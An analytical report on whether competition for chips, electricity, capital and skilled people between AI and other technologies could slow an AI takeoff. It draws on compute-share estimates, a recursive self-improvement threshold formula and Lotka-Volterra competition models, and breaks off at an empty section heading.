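# Resource competition between AI and other technologies as a constraint on takeoff speed

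## What is takeoff speed, and how could other technologies slow it?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from about human-level ability at AI research to ability far beyond any human's, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. AI developers need chips, electricity, money and skilled people to make this progress. Phone makers, car makers, factory owners, grid operators and scientists in other fields need them too. If other users keep enough of these inputs, AI may improve more slowly than its software would otherwise allow.

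Scarce inputs are a common reason for expecting a slow takeoff. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the things AI cannot speed up will hold back the things it can. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, disputes the claim that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. Neither writes mainly about rival technologies, so the case that competition with them would slow takeoff has to be pieced together.

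### Speed, dates and effects

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes AI timelines, which forecast when advanced AI will arrive, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens afterwards. A chip shortage that delays the first capable AI researcher by a year changes the timeline, but it lengthens the takeoff only if the shortage persists or if developers start the takeoff with fewer chips than they would otherwise have had. The two are still related. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) points out that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff starts later, because earlier, weaker systems did less to speed up the work.

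Any measurement of takeoff speed needs two endpoints, and authors choose them differently. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) borrows its endpoints from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The takeoff begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that a developer working at full speed would take a year and a half to get there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much wider scale, on which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. How much a delay matters depends on the baseline, since six extra months would lengthen an eighteen-month takeoff by a third but hardly change a thirty-year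 one.

All of these durations describe what AI systems can do. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how fast those abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI changes the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff by its economic impact. He calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Either kind of takeoff could be faster than the other. AI might improve quickly inside a few companies while regulation and scarce equipment keep it out of the wider economy for decades. Or businesses might adopt each new system faster than the last, so that economic effects accelerate more sharply than capabilities do.

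### Cowen's case for a slow takeoff

How far Cowen's argument applies depends on this distinction. He starts from the premise that the inputs to production do not all increase at the same rate. If AI generated good drug ideas ten times faster but the US Food and Drug Administration still approved drugs at its old pace, approval would become the constraint and most of the new ideas would be delayed. Slow adopters, hostile staff and limited energy can create similar bottlenecks.

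Cowen adds two further mechanisms. Less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and many of them, such as government and subsidy-dependent sectors, will adopt AI late or badly. And in some kinds of work, the worst performer sets the standard for the whole team (the O-ring model in economics). He expects people to soon be the worst performers on teams that include AI, which would waste much of the extra machine intelligence. Cowen's self-described guess is that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a later Cowen keynote with much the same figure, a rise from about 2% to about 2.5%.

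Competition for physical inputs plays a small part in this argument. The essay mentions energy only in passing. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) reproduces a list of constraints that Cowen gave to *The Economist*, and energy comes first in it. The post also includes the general principle that the stronger AI becomes, the more tightly the other inputs bind. But Cowen says he is not pessimistic about what AI models will be able to do, and his argument is for a slow impact takeoff.

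The argument applies to capabilities only if AI research is itself a kind of production whose other inputs lag behind. This is plausible because AI research runs on chips and power. The drug example doesn't support it, though, because a company that uses AI to improve AI does not need a regulator's approval for each experiment. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" school that applies the argument to capabilities. On this view, a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds people, because progress depends on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. Critics answer that very capable systems would find ways around such obstacles.

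### The feedback loop and what it consumes

The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts its mathematical treatment from that passage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version. Better AI systems do more of the research, and do it faster, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and that workforce then produces better AI systems. Part of this is already happening, since AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it.

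A loop of this kind need not accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state what it would take. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to train a system of a given ability. Let C be the capability of AI systems, and let Ȧ be the rate at which researchers, human or artificial, find further improvements in A. Write ε(Y, X) for the percentage change in Y that follows from a one percent rise in X. With human labour and computing power held fixed, efficiency growth speeds up by itself when

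ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. In most industries it is well below one, because the easy ideas are found first. The product measures the feedback through AI, multiplying how much a gain in efficiency raises capability by how much that capability adds to research. If the sum of the first term and the product is below one, growth fades. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop below this threshold at present, though it is getting stronger.

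Scarcity can weaken the links in this loop. Automated researchers need chips to run on, more chips to test their ideas in experiments, and still more to train the next model. All of this is research compute, the computing power that a developer spends on improving AI rather than on serving customers. The loop also uses data and, for now, human researchers. If AI can do only some of the research, or if experiments are essential and chips for them are scarce, then each further rise in C adds less to Ȧ, and the product in the formula shrinks.

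Besides chips, Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs, as things that could slow the loop. These would slow AI even if its developers owned every chip in the world. Rival technologies can slow AI only by taking chips, power, money and people, not by making new ideas harder to find.

How much other technologies can take from AI depends on the kind of takeoff. In a software-only takeoff, better algorithms drive progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Forethought simulates this case by holding compute constant and letting the supply of AI researchers grow with the quality of the software. Such a takeoff could be fast because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires factories and construction that take years. Other industries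 cannot reclaim chips already in data centres, so in a takeoff of a few months they would matter mainly through their effect on the initial stock. Over several years, most of the chips in use would be new, and competition for factory space would have time to affect AI's supply.

Two slower feedback loops are more exposed to competition for resources. In one, which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls the hardware-mediated path, AI helps to design and make chips, and the extra chips run more AI. In the other, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this second loop already operates at individual firms, which can afford more chips "without substantially altering factor prices". Competition threatens that condition, because once AI developers buy a large part of the world's output of some component, their purchases push up its price,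 and each dollar of revenue buys less hardware.

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of compute would halt the software loop. One argument that it would, which Davidson describes and disputes in an essay for Forethought, is that research labour and compute are complements, so neither can easily replace the other. A developer with millions of automated researchers and too few chips would then have far more ideas than it could test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two members of the same group considered shortages of data and of each type of compute. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded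 that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that chip fabrication or grid expansion could turn out to be the binding constraint, but they think this is unlikely. Yet they also expect that if AI took over its own development completely, the availability of compute and the discovery of efficiencies would set the pace, which implies that compute matters more as people contribute less.

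Most of this debate is about what follows if the supply of compute is small, rather than what determines that supply. Competition from other technologies is one reason it might be small.

### What makes an input rivalrous

An input is rivalrous when one user's share leaves less for everyone else. Engineers' time and investors' money are rivalrous, because an hour or a dollar that goes to an AI company cannot also go to a car maker. Algorithms and most data are not rivalrous, since many companies can use them at once.

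In any given hour, an AI chip can run an experiment or answer customers' questions, and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds this trade-off into a model of takeoff. Before the chip was made, there was also competition for the production line, which could have made phone processors instead. A phone maker has no use for the finished AI chip, but a climate-modelling centre might. So some industries compete with AI for factory capacity and others for finished chips.

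Data centres compete with other electricity users, such as steel mills, for power at peak hours and for connections to the grid. A steel mill cannot use the same megawatt that a data centre is drawing, but a power station keeps supplying power hour after hour, and on a mild night there may be plenty for both. The competition is also local, because spare power in one region cannot supply a data centre in another unless transmission lines join them.

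Rivalry does not by itself create scarcity. Bricks are rivalrous and no forecast of AI progress turns on them, since brickmakers can make more.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that competition slows takeoff has no standard statement. The version below is a reconstruction, and it needs every one of its premises.

| Premise | How it could fail | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
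| AI progress needs certain inputs, such as chips and power. | Better software might stand in for them. | How much does AI research slow when it has less compute? |
| Other technologies need the same inputs. | They might use different chips, or draw power at other places and hours. | Who gives way when AI and other products need the same chips? Does AI lose power and grid equipment to other users? |
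| Supply cannot grow fast enough for everyone. | Producers might expand in time, perhaps with AI's help. | How long can AI grow by taking resources from other uses? |
| AI does not simply win the bidding. | AI developers might outbid everyone, and leave the shortage to others. | The chip and power questions again, and: Do capital and skilled people flow away from AI or towards it? |
| Less input means materially slower progress. | Developers might economise, so that the delay is slight. | How much does AI research slow when it has less compute? How many months could competition add to a takeoff? |

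The premise about supply has had less study than one might expect. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges in a footnote that heavy demand could drive chip prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy. The footnote does not analyse the size of this effect, which it says depends on how quickly chip production can expand.

The bidding premise looks the most fragile. If AI developers pay double for memory chips and phone makers cut production as a result, the shortage slows phones rather than AI. Evidence that AI makes other goods more expensive is therefore weak evidence that those goods hold AI back, and may suggest the opposite. A milder form of the premise still holds, because a developer who wins every auction at a higher price gets fewer chips for the same budget.

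Formal models represent how the premises interact, which testing them one at a time leaves out. Some borrow from ecology and treat technologies as species that depend on the same resources. Others, such as Davidson's takeoff model, track investment and AI progress across a whole economy.

### Three rivals, and a race

"Other technologies" include products outside AI, such as phones, cars and grid equipment, which compete with AI for inputs in open markets. Inputs move slowly between these products and AI because factories and contracts take time to change.

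Other kinds of AI compete more directly with research on general-purpose models because they can use the same chips. Video generators and driving systems, for example, do little to automate AI research, so total spending on AI can rise without much of it going into the feedback loop.

AI research competes most closely with the developer's own commercial services. A chip that is serving customers can't be used for research at the same time, but the developer can reassign it much faster than a new one can be built. Revenue from customers also helps fund the next batch of chips, so serving them reduces research now but may increase it later. Whether different kinds and uses of AI slow one another therefore has to be assessed separately from whether phones or cars slow AI.

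Competition between AI companies is different from competition between AI and other technologies, and may well speed AI up. Sarma and colleagues note that firms may be spending heavily because they fear the consequences of a competitor building advanced AI first, regardless of how near they think it is. This spending draws chips, power and people from other industries to AI. It also divides the chips among more owners, some of whom will run the same experiments.

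## How long can AI grow by taking resources from other uses?

An AI company can use more chips if factories make more in total (expansion) or if it takes a larger share of what they already make (reallocation). Reallocation can be quick because it needs no new factory, but no share can exceed 100%, and most will stop well short of that.

### The share rule

Let U be AI's use of some input, s its share of that input, and S the total supply:

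U = s × S

Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so

growth of U = growth of s + growth of S

Growth of s is reallocation, and growth of S is expansion. The two add up exactly if each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly multiple, which makes quadrupling a rate of 1.39 and tripling a rate of 1.10. Once the share reaches its ceiling, its growth falls to zero and only expansion remains. The time until then is

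T = ln(ceiling share / present share) / (AI growth rate − supply growth rate)

The numerator measures how far AI's share can still rise. The denominator is how much faster AI's use grows than supply, which determines how quickly the share approaches its ceiling. If AI's use grows no faster than supply, the share never rises and the ceiling is irrelevant.

If a lab's computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, the lab's share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3) and doubles in about 2.4 years (0.69 ÷ 0.29). A 20% share would reach 80% in 4.8 years, and going from 80% to 100% would take only about nine more months.

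Compute keeps growing after a lab hits the ceiling, but more slowly. This lab's compute would triple each year instead of quadrupling, so it would double every seven and a half months instead of every six. Two years after hitting the ceiling, the lab would have nine times as much compute as it had then, rather than sixteen times.

### How much compute the leading labs use

The growth rates in this example come from Josh You's essay for Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and power behind AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (AI chips introduced in 2022) that could do the same number of calculations per second at peak.

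By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Josh You estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, training and serving customers, or 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%.

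Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it serves Google's cloud customers or runs the recommender systems that choose advertisements and posts. This makes it harder to estimate how much goes to their frontier labs, the divisions that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Josh You's first-pass guess is about half, or roughly 15% of the world total. By that estimate, the five best-resourced labs have less than half of all AI compute. Smaller developers, openly released models, video and audio generators, biology, robotics and recommender systems probably use most of the rest.

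Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) refines these figures. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's lab and 0.62 million for xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. If only 12 million were running, the five labs had slightly over half, so the "less than half" claim depends on how quickly data centres install their chips. The estimates for individual labs are also uncertain, and the 90% range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

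The later estimates build on the essay, so their agreement with it does not independently confirm it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) provides a better test by estimating OpenAI's chips in two ways. Converting the power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres into chips gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives a similar 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending at only 42% of OpenAI's.

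### How fast the share is rising

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most relevant labs here because their compute has been growing faster than the world's. The global stock roughly tripled in 2025, while on Epoch AI's later estimates the two labs' combined compute grew 4.9-fold, from about 0.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Some of this growth may come from a change of method, since Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2024 compute from spending and its 2025 compute from power. If spending-based figures are used for OpenAI in both years, the combined growth is about fourfold, the rate in Josh You's example.

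Newer data show slower growth in supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. New capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

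The table applies the formula to these rates, starting in each case from a 20% share.

| Growth rates assumed | Yearly growth of the share | Time to reach 40% | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs 4×, world 3× (Josh You's example) | 33% | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Labs 4.9×, world 3× (the two labs in 2025) | 63% | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Labs 4×, world 2.6× (Anthropic's spending, newer supply) | 54% | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
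| Labs 3×, world 2.6× (OpenAI's spending, newer supply) | 15% | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

The answers range from about three years to nearly ten because T depends on a small difference between two large and uncertain growth rates. The last two rows also use spending as a proxy for computing power. Josh You reports that the hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI had paid that increase on all its compute, tripling its spending would have bought only 2.3 times as much compute, and its share would have fallen. Long-term contracts and more efficient chips would raise that figure. It seems fairly safe to say that Anthropic's share is rising, but the rate at which the two labs' combined share is rising is much less certain.

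Training runs have already grown for years partly by taking resources from other uses. Epoch AI found that total computing power from Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, while the compute in the largest language-model training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. The largest runs must therefore have used a rising share of Nvidia's total, except to the extent that developers ran chips for longer or used other makers' chips. A share that doubles every year rises 32-fold in five years, which is possible only if it starts at about 3% or less.

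### When the headroom runs out

If OpenAI and Anthropic's compute keeps growing faster than the industry's, there will eventually be little left for them to take from others, and total chip production will limit their growth. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies had 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If four or five labs grow at that pace instead of two, they will reach the limit sooner.

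From then on, a lab could keep quadrupling its compute only if the whole industry did too. The essay puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and notes that it already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies that lead AI data centre construction. In 2025 the hyperscalers raised their capital spending by about 70%, and the world's compute tripled. At the same ratio, quadrupling compute every year would require spending to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $12 trillion in 2030, about a tenth of today's world output. Josh You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

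The essay forecasts that frontier labs will slow down, dominate the industry, or both. It does not predict that AI progress will stop. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years, new chips would keep improving, and labs could keep training new models with the compute they had.

The ceiling is uncertain, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of these owners have profitable uses of their own for the chips. Josh You thinks better recommender systems could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta, which will not give up those chips cheaply. Long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining compute.

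A lab can still pay to take over compute that is already committed to another user. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Because this compute came from another frontier lab, the deal raised Anthropic's share of compute but not the combined share of frontier labs.

### A product of shares

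Josh You's calculation stops at the world's supply of AI chips. That supply depends in turn on how much of the world's chip-making capacity goes to AI. One lab's research compute can be written as a product of five factors:

R = r × m × a × W × p

- r is the share of its compute that the lab spends on research.
- m is the lab's share of all AI computing power.
- a is AI's share of leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs that factories process with the most advanced methods.
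- W is the total number of those wafers.
- p is the computing power that each AI wafer yields.

The growth rate of R is the sum of the growth rates of the five factors. Only W and p can grow without limit, because the other three are shares. Research competes with the lab's own customers for r, the lab competes with other users of AI chips for m, and AI competes with phones and other electronics for a. Memory chips, which AI processors also need, have a similar chain of shares, and the scarcer component sets the limit.

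These shares can move in opposite directions. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, but research took a larger share in 2024. Its research compute therefore grew more slowly than its total compute.

Reallocation can raise R only once. Suppose that a lab could raise r from 50% to 80%, and that it and its closest competitor could together go from 20% of AI compute to 80%. The first change would multiply the lab's research compute by 1.6 and the second by 4, for a total of 6.4. A lab whose research compute quadruples every year would use up that gain in 16 months. After that, further growth would have to come from AI's share of wafers and from expansion.

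Part of the growth in AI computing capacity comes from resources taken from other uses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that performance per chip improves about 1.6-fold a year over the long run. If new AI capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must also grow roughly 1.6-fold a year. Some of those extra chips come from new factory capacity, and some come from capacity that would otherwise have made something else.

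A lab could therefore slow down twice, first when it runs out of AI chips to take from other AI users and again when AI runs out of wafers to take from other products. Suppose total wafer output grew by 10% a year and computing power per wafer grew 1.6-fold a year. Once no share could rise further, new AI compute would grow only about 1.8-fold a year, doubling in nearly 15 months. The 10% is an assumption, and 1.6-fold may be too high because a larger chip uses more of the wafer.

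New wafers add to the existing stock of chips, so slower production takes time to affect the compute that labs can use. This delay is short at recent growth rates, because when the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old.

### What higher prices do

The calculation so far has taken the growth of supply as given, but in a market it depends on price. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output of a good rises when its price rises by one percent. If chip prices rise 10% and factories respond by making 1% more chips, the elasticity is 0.1.

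The elasticity for AI chips is low over a few months and higher over several years, because new capacity takes a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a large data centre, two years to upgrade a chip factory significantly, and four to five years to build a new cutting-edge one. Chip factories, memory makers and equipment suppliers also have to expand together, so extra capacity at one may achieve little by itself.

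Spending in 2026 looks consistent with a low short-run elasticity. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Financing is not the immediate obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with capital spending near $700 billion for the year. Some of that money was going towards data centres and power for later years.

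Based on the lead-time estimates, Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that growth in the labs' compute would soon slow. It estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. So far, the labs' spending has grown faster instead. This doesn't refute the argument, because a lab that can rent chips from somebody else doesn't have to wait for a factory, so reallocation can hide slow construction for a few years.

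Higher prices also raise the ceiling in the share formula. Some users who would have kept their chips at the old price will give them up at twice that price, so a lab willing to pay can increase its share. In the longer run, high prices also pay for new factories.

How much a buyer must pay depends on how much of the market it already has. AI gets whatever factories produce minus what everyone else buys. Let η be the supply elasticity of the whole market, d the percentage by which other users cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent, and s AI's share. The elasticity of the supply available to AI is then

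E = [η + (1 − s) × d] / s

The term (1 − s) × d is what other users release, and it shrinks as AI's share grows. Dividing by s expresses the gain as a percentage of what AI already uses. The next table shows the approximate price rise needed for AI to get 10% more of the input. It assumes d is 0.5 and η is 0.1 in the short run and 1.5 in the long run. These values are illustrative, not measured.

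| AI's present share | Price rise needed, short run | Price rise needed, long run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 14% | 3% |
| 80% | 40% | 5% |

Competition for resources slows AI's growth least when AI uses a small share of them and most when it uses nearly all of them. A small buyer can take a little from each of many other users without raising the price much. A buyer with 80% of the market has few users left to outbid, and those who remain are probably the ones who value the input most. Other users then hold so little that AI's growth is limited almost entirely by how fast producers can expand.

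This makes it risky to extrapolate from 2026. Even if AI companies can easily outbid phone makers while using a modest share of some component, the same increase in use may be very expensive once they use most of the supply. Judging by the long-run column, the problem should ease if producers have years to respond, but a takeoff of a year or two would end before they could open a new chip factory.

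AI can therefore grow this way for longer if its shares are small when a takeoff begins. At the growth rates in Josh You's example, labs that started an eighteen-month takeoff with 20% of AI compute would finish it with about 31%, and could draw on other users' chips throughout. If they started with 60% and could not exceed 80%, they would reach that limit after a year, and for the last six months their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

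## What do ecological models of competing technologies predict?

Under the share rule, AI grows at a constant rate until it reaches a ceiling, and other users of the input do not respond. Ecological growth models are more realistic because a technology's growth slows gradually as it approaches its ceiling, and its rivals grow or shrink in response to it. Forecasters have applied these models to competing technologies for decades, but rarely to AI.

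### Logistic growth

The simplest of these models has one technology and one limit:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

Here x is the amount of the technology in use, such as the number of AI chips running, and dx/dt is how fast that amount changes. K is the carrying capacity, the largest amount that the available resources can support. When x is far below K, the bracket is close to one and the technology grows nearly exponentially at rate r. It adds the most units per year when x reaches half of K, then levels off as x approaches K, so its growth over time follows an S-shaped curve.

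### Adding a rival

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised the original equations for interacting species in the 1920s. The competition version, with AI as x and a rival technology as y, is

dx/dt = r x (1 − (x + a y)/K)

dy/dt = s y (1 − (y + b x)/L)

The rival has its own growth rate s and carrying capacity L. The competition coefficient a measures how much of AI's capacity one unit of the rival uses. If a is 0.5, two units of the rival take as much room from AI as one more unit of AI would. The coefficient b measures AI's effect on the rival. *Characterizing Product Lifecycle in Online Marketing* (2017) applies the same equations to the sales of competing products.

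Suppose that both capacities are 100, a is 0.5, and the rival starts at 100 while AI is tiny. The rival then takes up half of AI's capacity, so AI begins at half its unhindered growth rate. The outcome depends on b. If b is 0.5, both technologies settle near 67. If b is 1.5, AI uses up the rival's entire capacity once it reaches about 67, so the rival shrinks until it disappears and AI reaches 100.

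Competition can therefore delay AI without lowering its final level. In the second case, if the two technologies have the same growth rate and AI starts at 1 and the rival at 99, their total stays at 100. AI then follows an ordinary logistic curve at half its normal growth rate, so every stage takes twice as long. With r at 1 per year, AI without the rival would at first grow 2.7-fold annually and would reach 50 in 4.6 years. With the rival, it would take 9.2 years.

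The delay is longer if the rival gives up its resources slowly. If s were 0.1 instead of 1, AI would climb to about 50 and then grow further only as the rival shrank. Getting from 50 to 75 would take roughly ten more years. In practice, s would depend on how quickly other industries can release factories, contracts and equipment.

The table gives the final levels for several pairs of coefficients, with the same capacities and a rival that starts at 100.

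| Effect of rival on AI (a) | Effect of AI on rival (b) | AI ends at | Rival ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 120 | 40 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 200 | 200 |

When both coefficients are 1.5, the winner depends on the starting point. *A Dynamic Model of Competition* (Escobido, 2009) compares this to the maxim that whoever has the deeper pockets wins. The paper also notes that winner-take-all models miss the case of mainframes, which kept a smaller market of their own after personal computers arrived.

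These equations don't describe competition for a single shared input well. If a factory makes 100 wafers, and AI and phones each need one wafer per unit, then a and b are both exactly 1, and a phone industry that already used every wafer would leave AI no room to grow. In a real market, AI developers could offer more for the wafers. The equations contain no prices, so a has to represent the rival's ability to hold on to resources as well as the amount it uses. As a result, a cannot be calculated from engineering data alone.

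### When technologies help each other

A negative coefficient in the table means that one technology raises the other's capacity. If a is −0.5, each unit of the rival adds half a unit to AI's capacity. When both coefficients are negative, both technologies end above the level they could reach alone. Escobido's example of this mutual benefit is computer hardware and software. If the product of the two negative coefficients is one or more, the model has no upper limit.

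When only one coefficient is negative, one technology gains at the other's expense, as a predator gains at its prey's. Novozhilov's lecture notes, *Ecological interactions*, include another possibility called amensalism, in which one species harms another without being affected itself. AI and phones would have this relationship if phone makers lost chips to AI but could not bid any back. The competition would then hold back phones but have no effect on AI's growth.

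In *Multi-mode interaction among technologies* (1997), Utterback and Pistorius argued that competition, mutual benefit and predation are all common between technologies, and that a pair of technologies can move from one to another over time. They had presented a mathematical version in *A Lotka-Volterra model for multi-mode technological interaction* (1996). *A framework for analysis of multi-mode interaction among technologies* (2011) expands the list to six types of interaction, using the history of alternative transport fuels in Sweden.

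Escobido illustrates such a shift with disk drives. At first, 3.5-inch drives were used in portable computers and 5.25-inch drives in desktops, so both could grow. As the smaller drives improved, they took the cheaper end of the desktop market. *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations* (Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz, 2018) argues that this order is typical. New and old products often stimulate each other at first, and may then pass through a predator-prey stage before they become pure competitors.

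AI and consumer electronics may have followed a similar path. Phone sales helped pay for the advanced chip factories that AI processors now use, and the two industries now compete for those factories' output. A model with one fixed, positive coefficient would represent the present rivalry but not the earlier benefit to AI.

### Growth that speeds itself up

In these equations, a technology grows exponentially while resources are plentiful. AI that improves AI could grow faster, because its growth rate would rise as it grew. This would change the timing but not the final levels in the table, because growth would still stop when the resources ran out.

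If AI's growth rate doubles every time AI doubles, and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. A rival that halved the growth rate throughout would add a year to the first doubling and slightly less than a year to all the later ones combined, so competition would delay AI most at the start. Later, AI could use up the available resources much faster than other industries could shrink, and its growth would then depend on how quickly they released more.

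A carrying capacity does not by itself imply a slow takeoff. Ord points out that faster-than-exponential growth can describe a process well even if the process eventually levels off, and that the plateau might be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. He also emphasises the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. Unless it shrinks towards zero, capabilities cannot approach infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds. Scarce chips could lengthen the generation time by making a developer wait to train its next model.

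The meaning of x also matters. If x counts AI chips, the carrying capacity limits the amount of AI hardware but doesn't set any particular limit on AI's capabilities, which could rise steeply in a software-only takeoff while x stayed level.

### From curve fitting to equipment lifetimes

Technology forecasters adopted these models mainly to describe how a new product replaces an old one. *Comeback kids* (2014) traces the approach to work by Batten, Karmeshu and Bhargava in the 1980s. Escobido lists later applications, including ballpoint pens replacing fountain pens and nylon tyre cord replacing rayon. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Pistorius and Utterback adapted the equations to the performance of two technologies rather than the number of units in use. *The hybrid dilemma* (2025) uses the models to simulate whether hybrid technologies are a temporary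 step in a transition or a lasting part of it.

This popularity is not evidence that the equations are accurate. *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (2025) notes that the Lotka-Volterra predator-prey model is so simple that ecologists seldom use it. Forecasters usually fit the coefficients to past data, which gives little guidance about a technology that has only just appeared.

In *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, Mercure (2013) tried to solve this problem by deriving the equations from how equipment wears out and how manufacturers expand. He started with the example of cars replacing horses. The total number of vehicles was growing, but each technology's share followed a logistic curve, and the two curves crossed around 1915.

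In Mercure's theory, units of each technology "die" when their owners scrap them. New units come from factories, and manufacturers build more factories by reinvesting part of their income from sales. The number of buyers who switch from an old technology to a new one in a given year is the product of four quantities:

- the number of units of all kinds that owners scrap that year
- the old technology's share of those scrapped units
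- the fraction of buyers who prefer the new technology to the old one
- the new technology's share of total production capacity

The last of these explains why a popular product can still spread slowly. Most buyers cannot get it until its makers have sold enough to pay for more factories. Subtracting the buyers who switch the other way, and assuming that products and factories last about equally long, Mercure arrives at the Lotka-Volterra equations. For two technologies, the new one's share S follows

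dS/dt = α S (1 − S)

where α depends on buyers' preferences, how fast each industry can expand, and how long the equipment lasts. If every buyer prefers the new technology and both industries can expand equally fast, α is one divided by the equipment's lifetime. The new technology then takes about 4.4 lifetimes to go from 10% to 90% of the market. For equipment that lasts five years, that is 22 years, far longer than a takeoff of a year or two. An industry that can expand faster than its rival would shorten this.

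The 22-year figure is a poor guide for AI because AI competes with other products differently from how cars competed with horses. Cars and horses provided the same service, so a car could replace a horse only when somebody needed a new means of transport. AI chips and phone chips do different jobs but compete for factory capacity, and a chip maker can shift production to AI chips without waiting for existing phones to wear out. Mercure says that his equations do not suit mobile phones, because phones have much shorter lives than the equipment that makes them. His theory also leaves out the invention of new technologies, and he says that it still needs full validation against historical data.

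### Fitting the curves to AI

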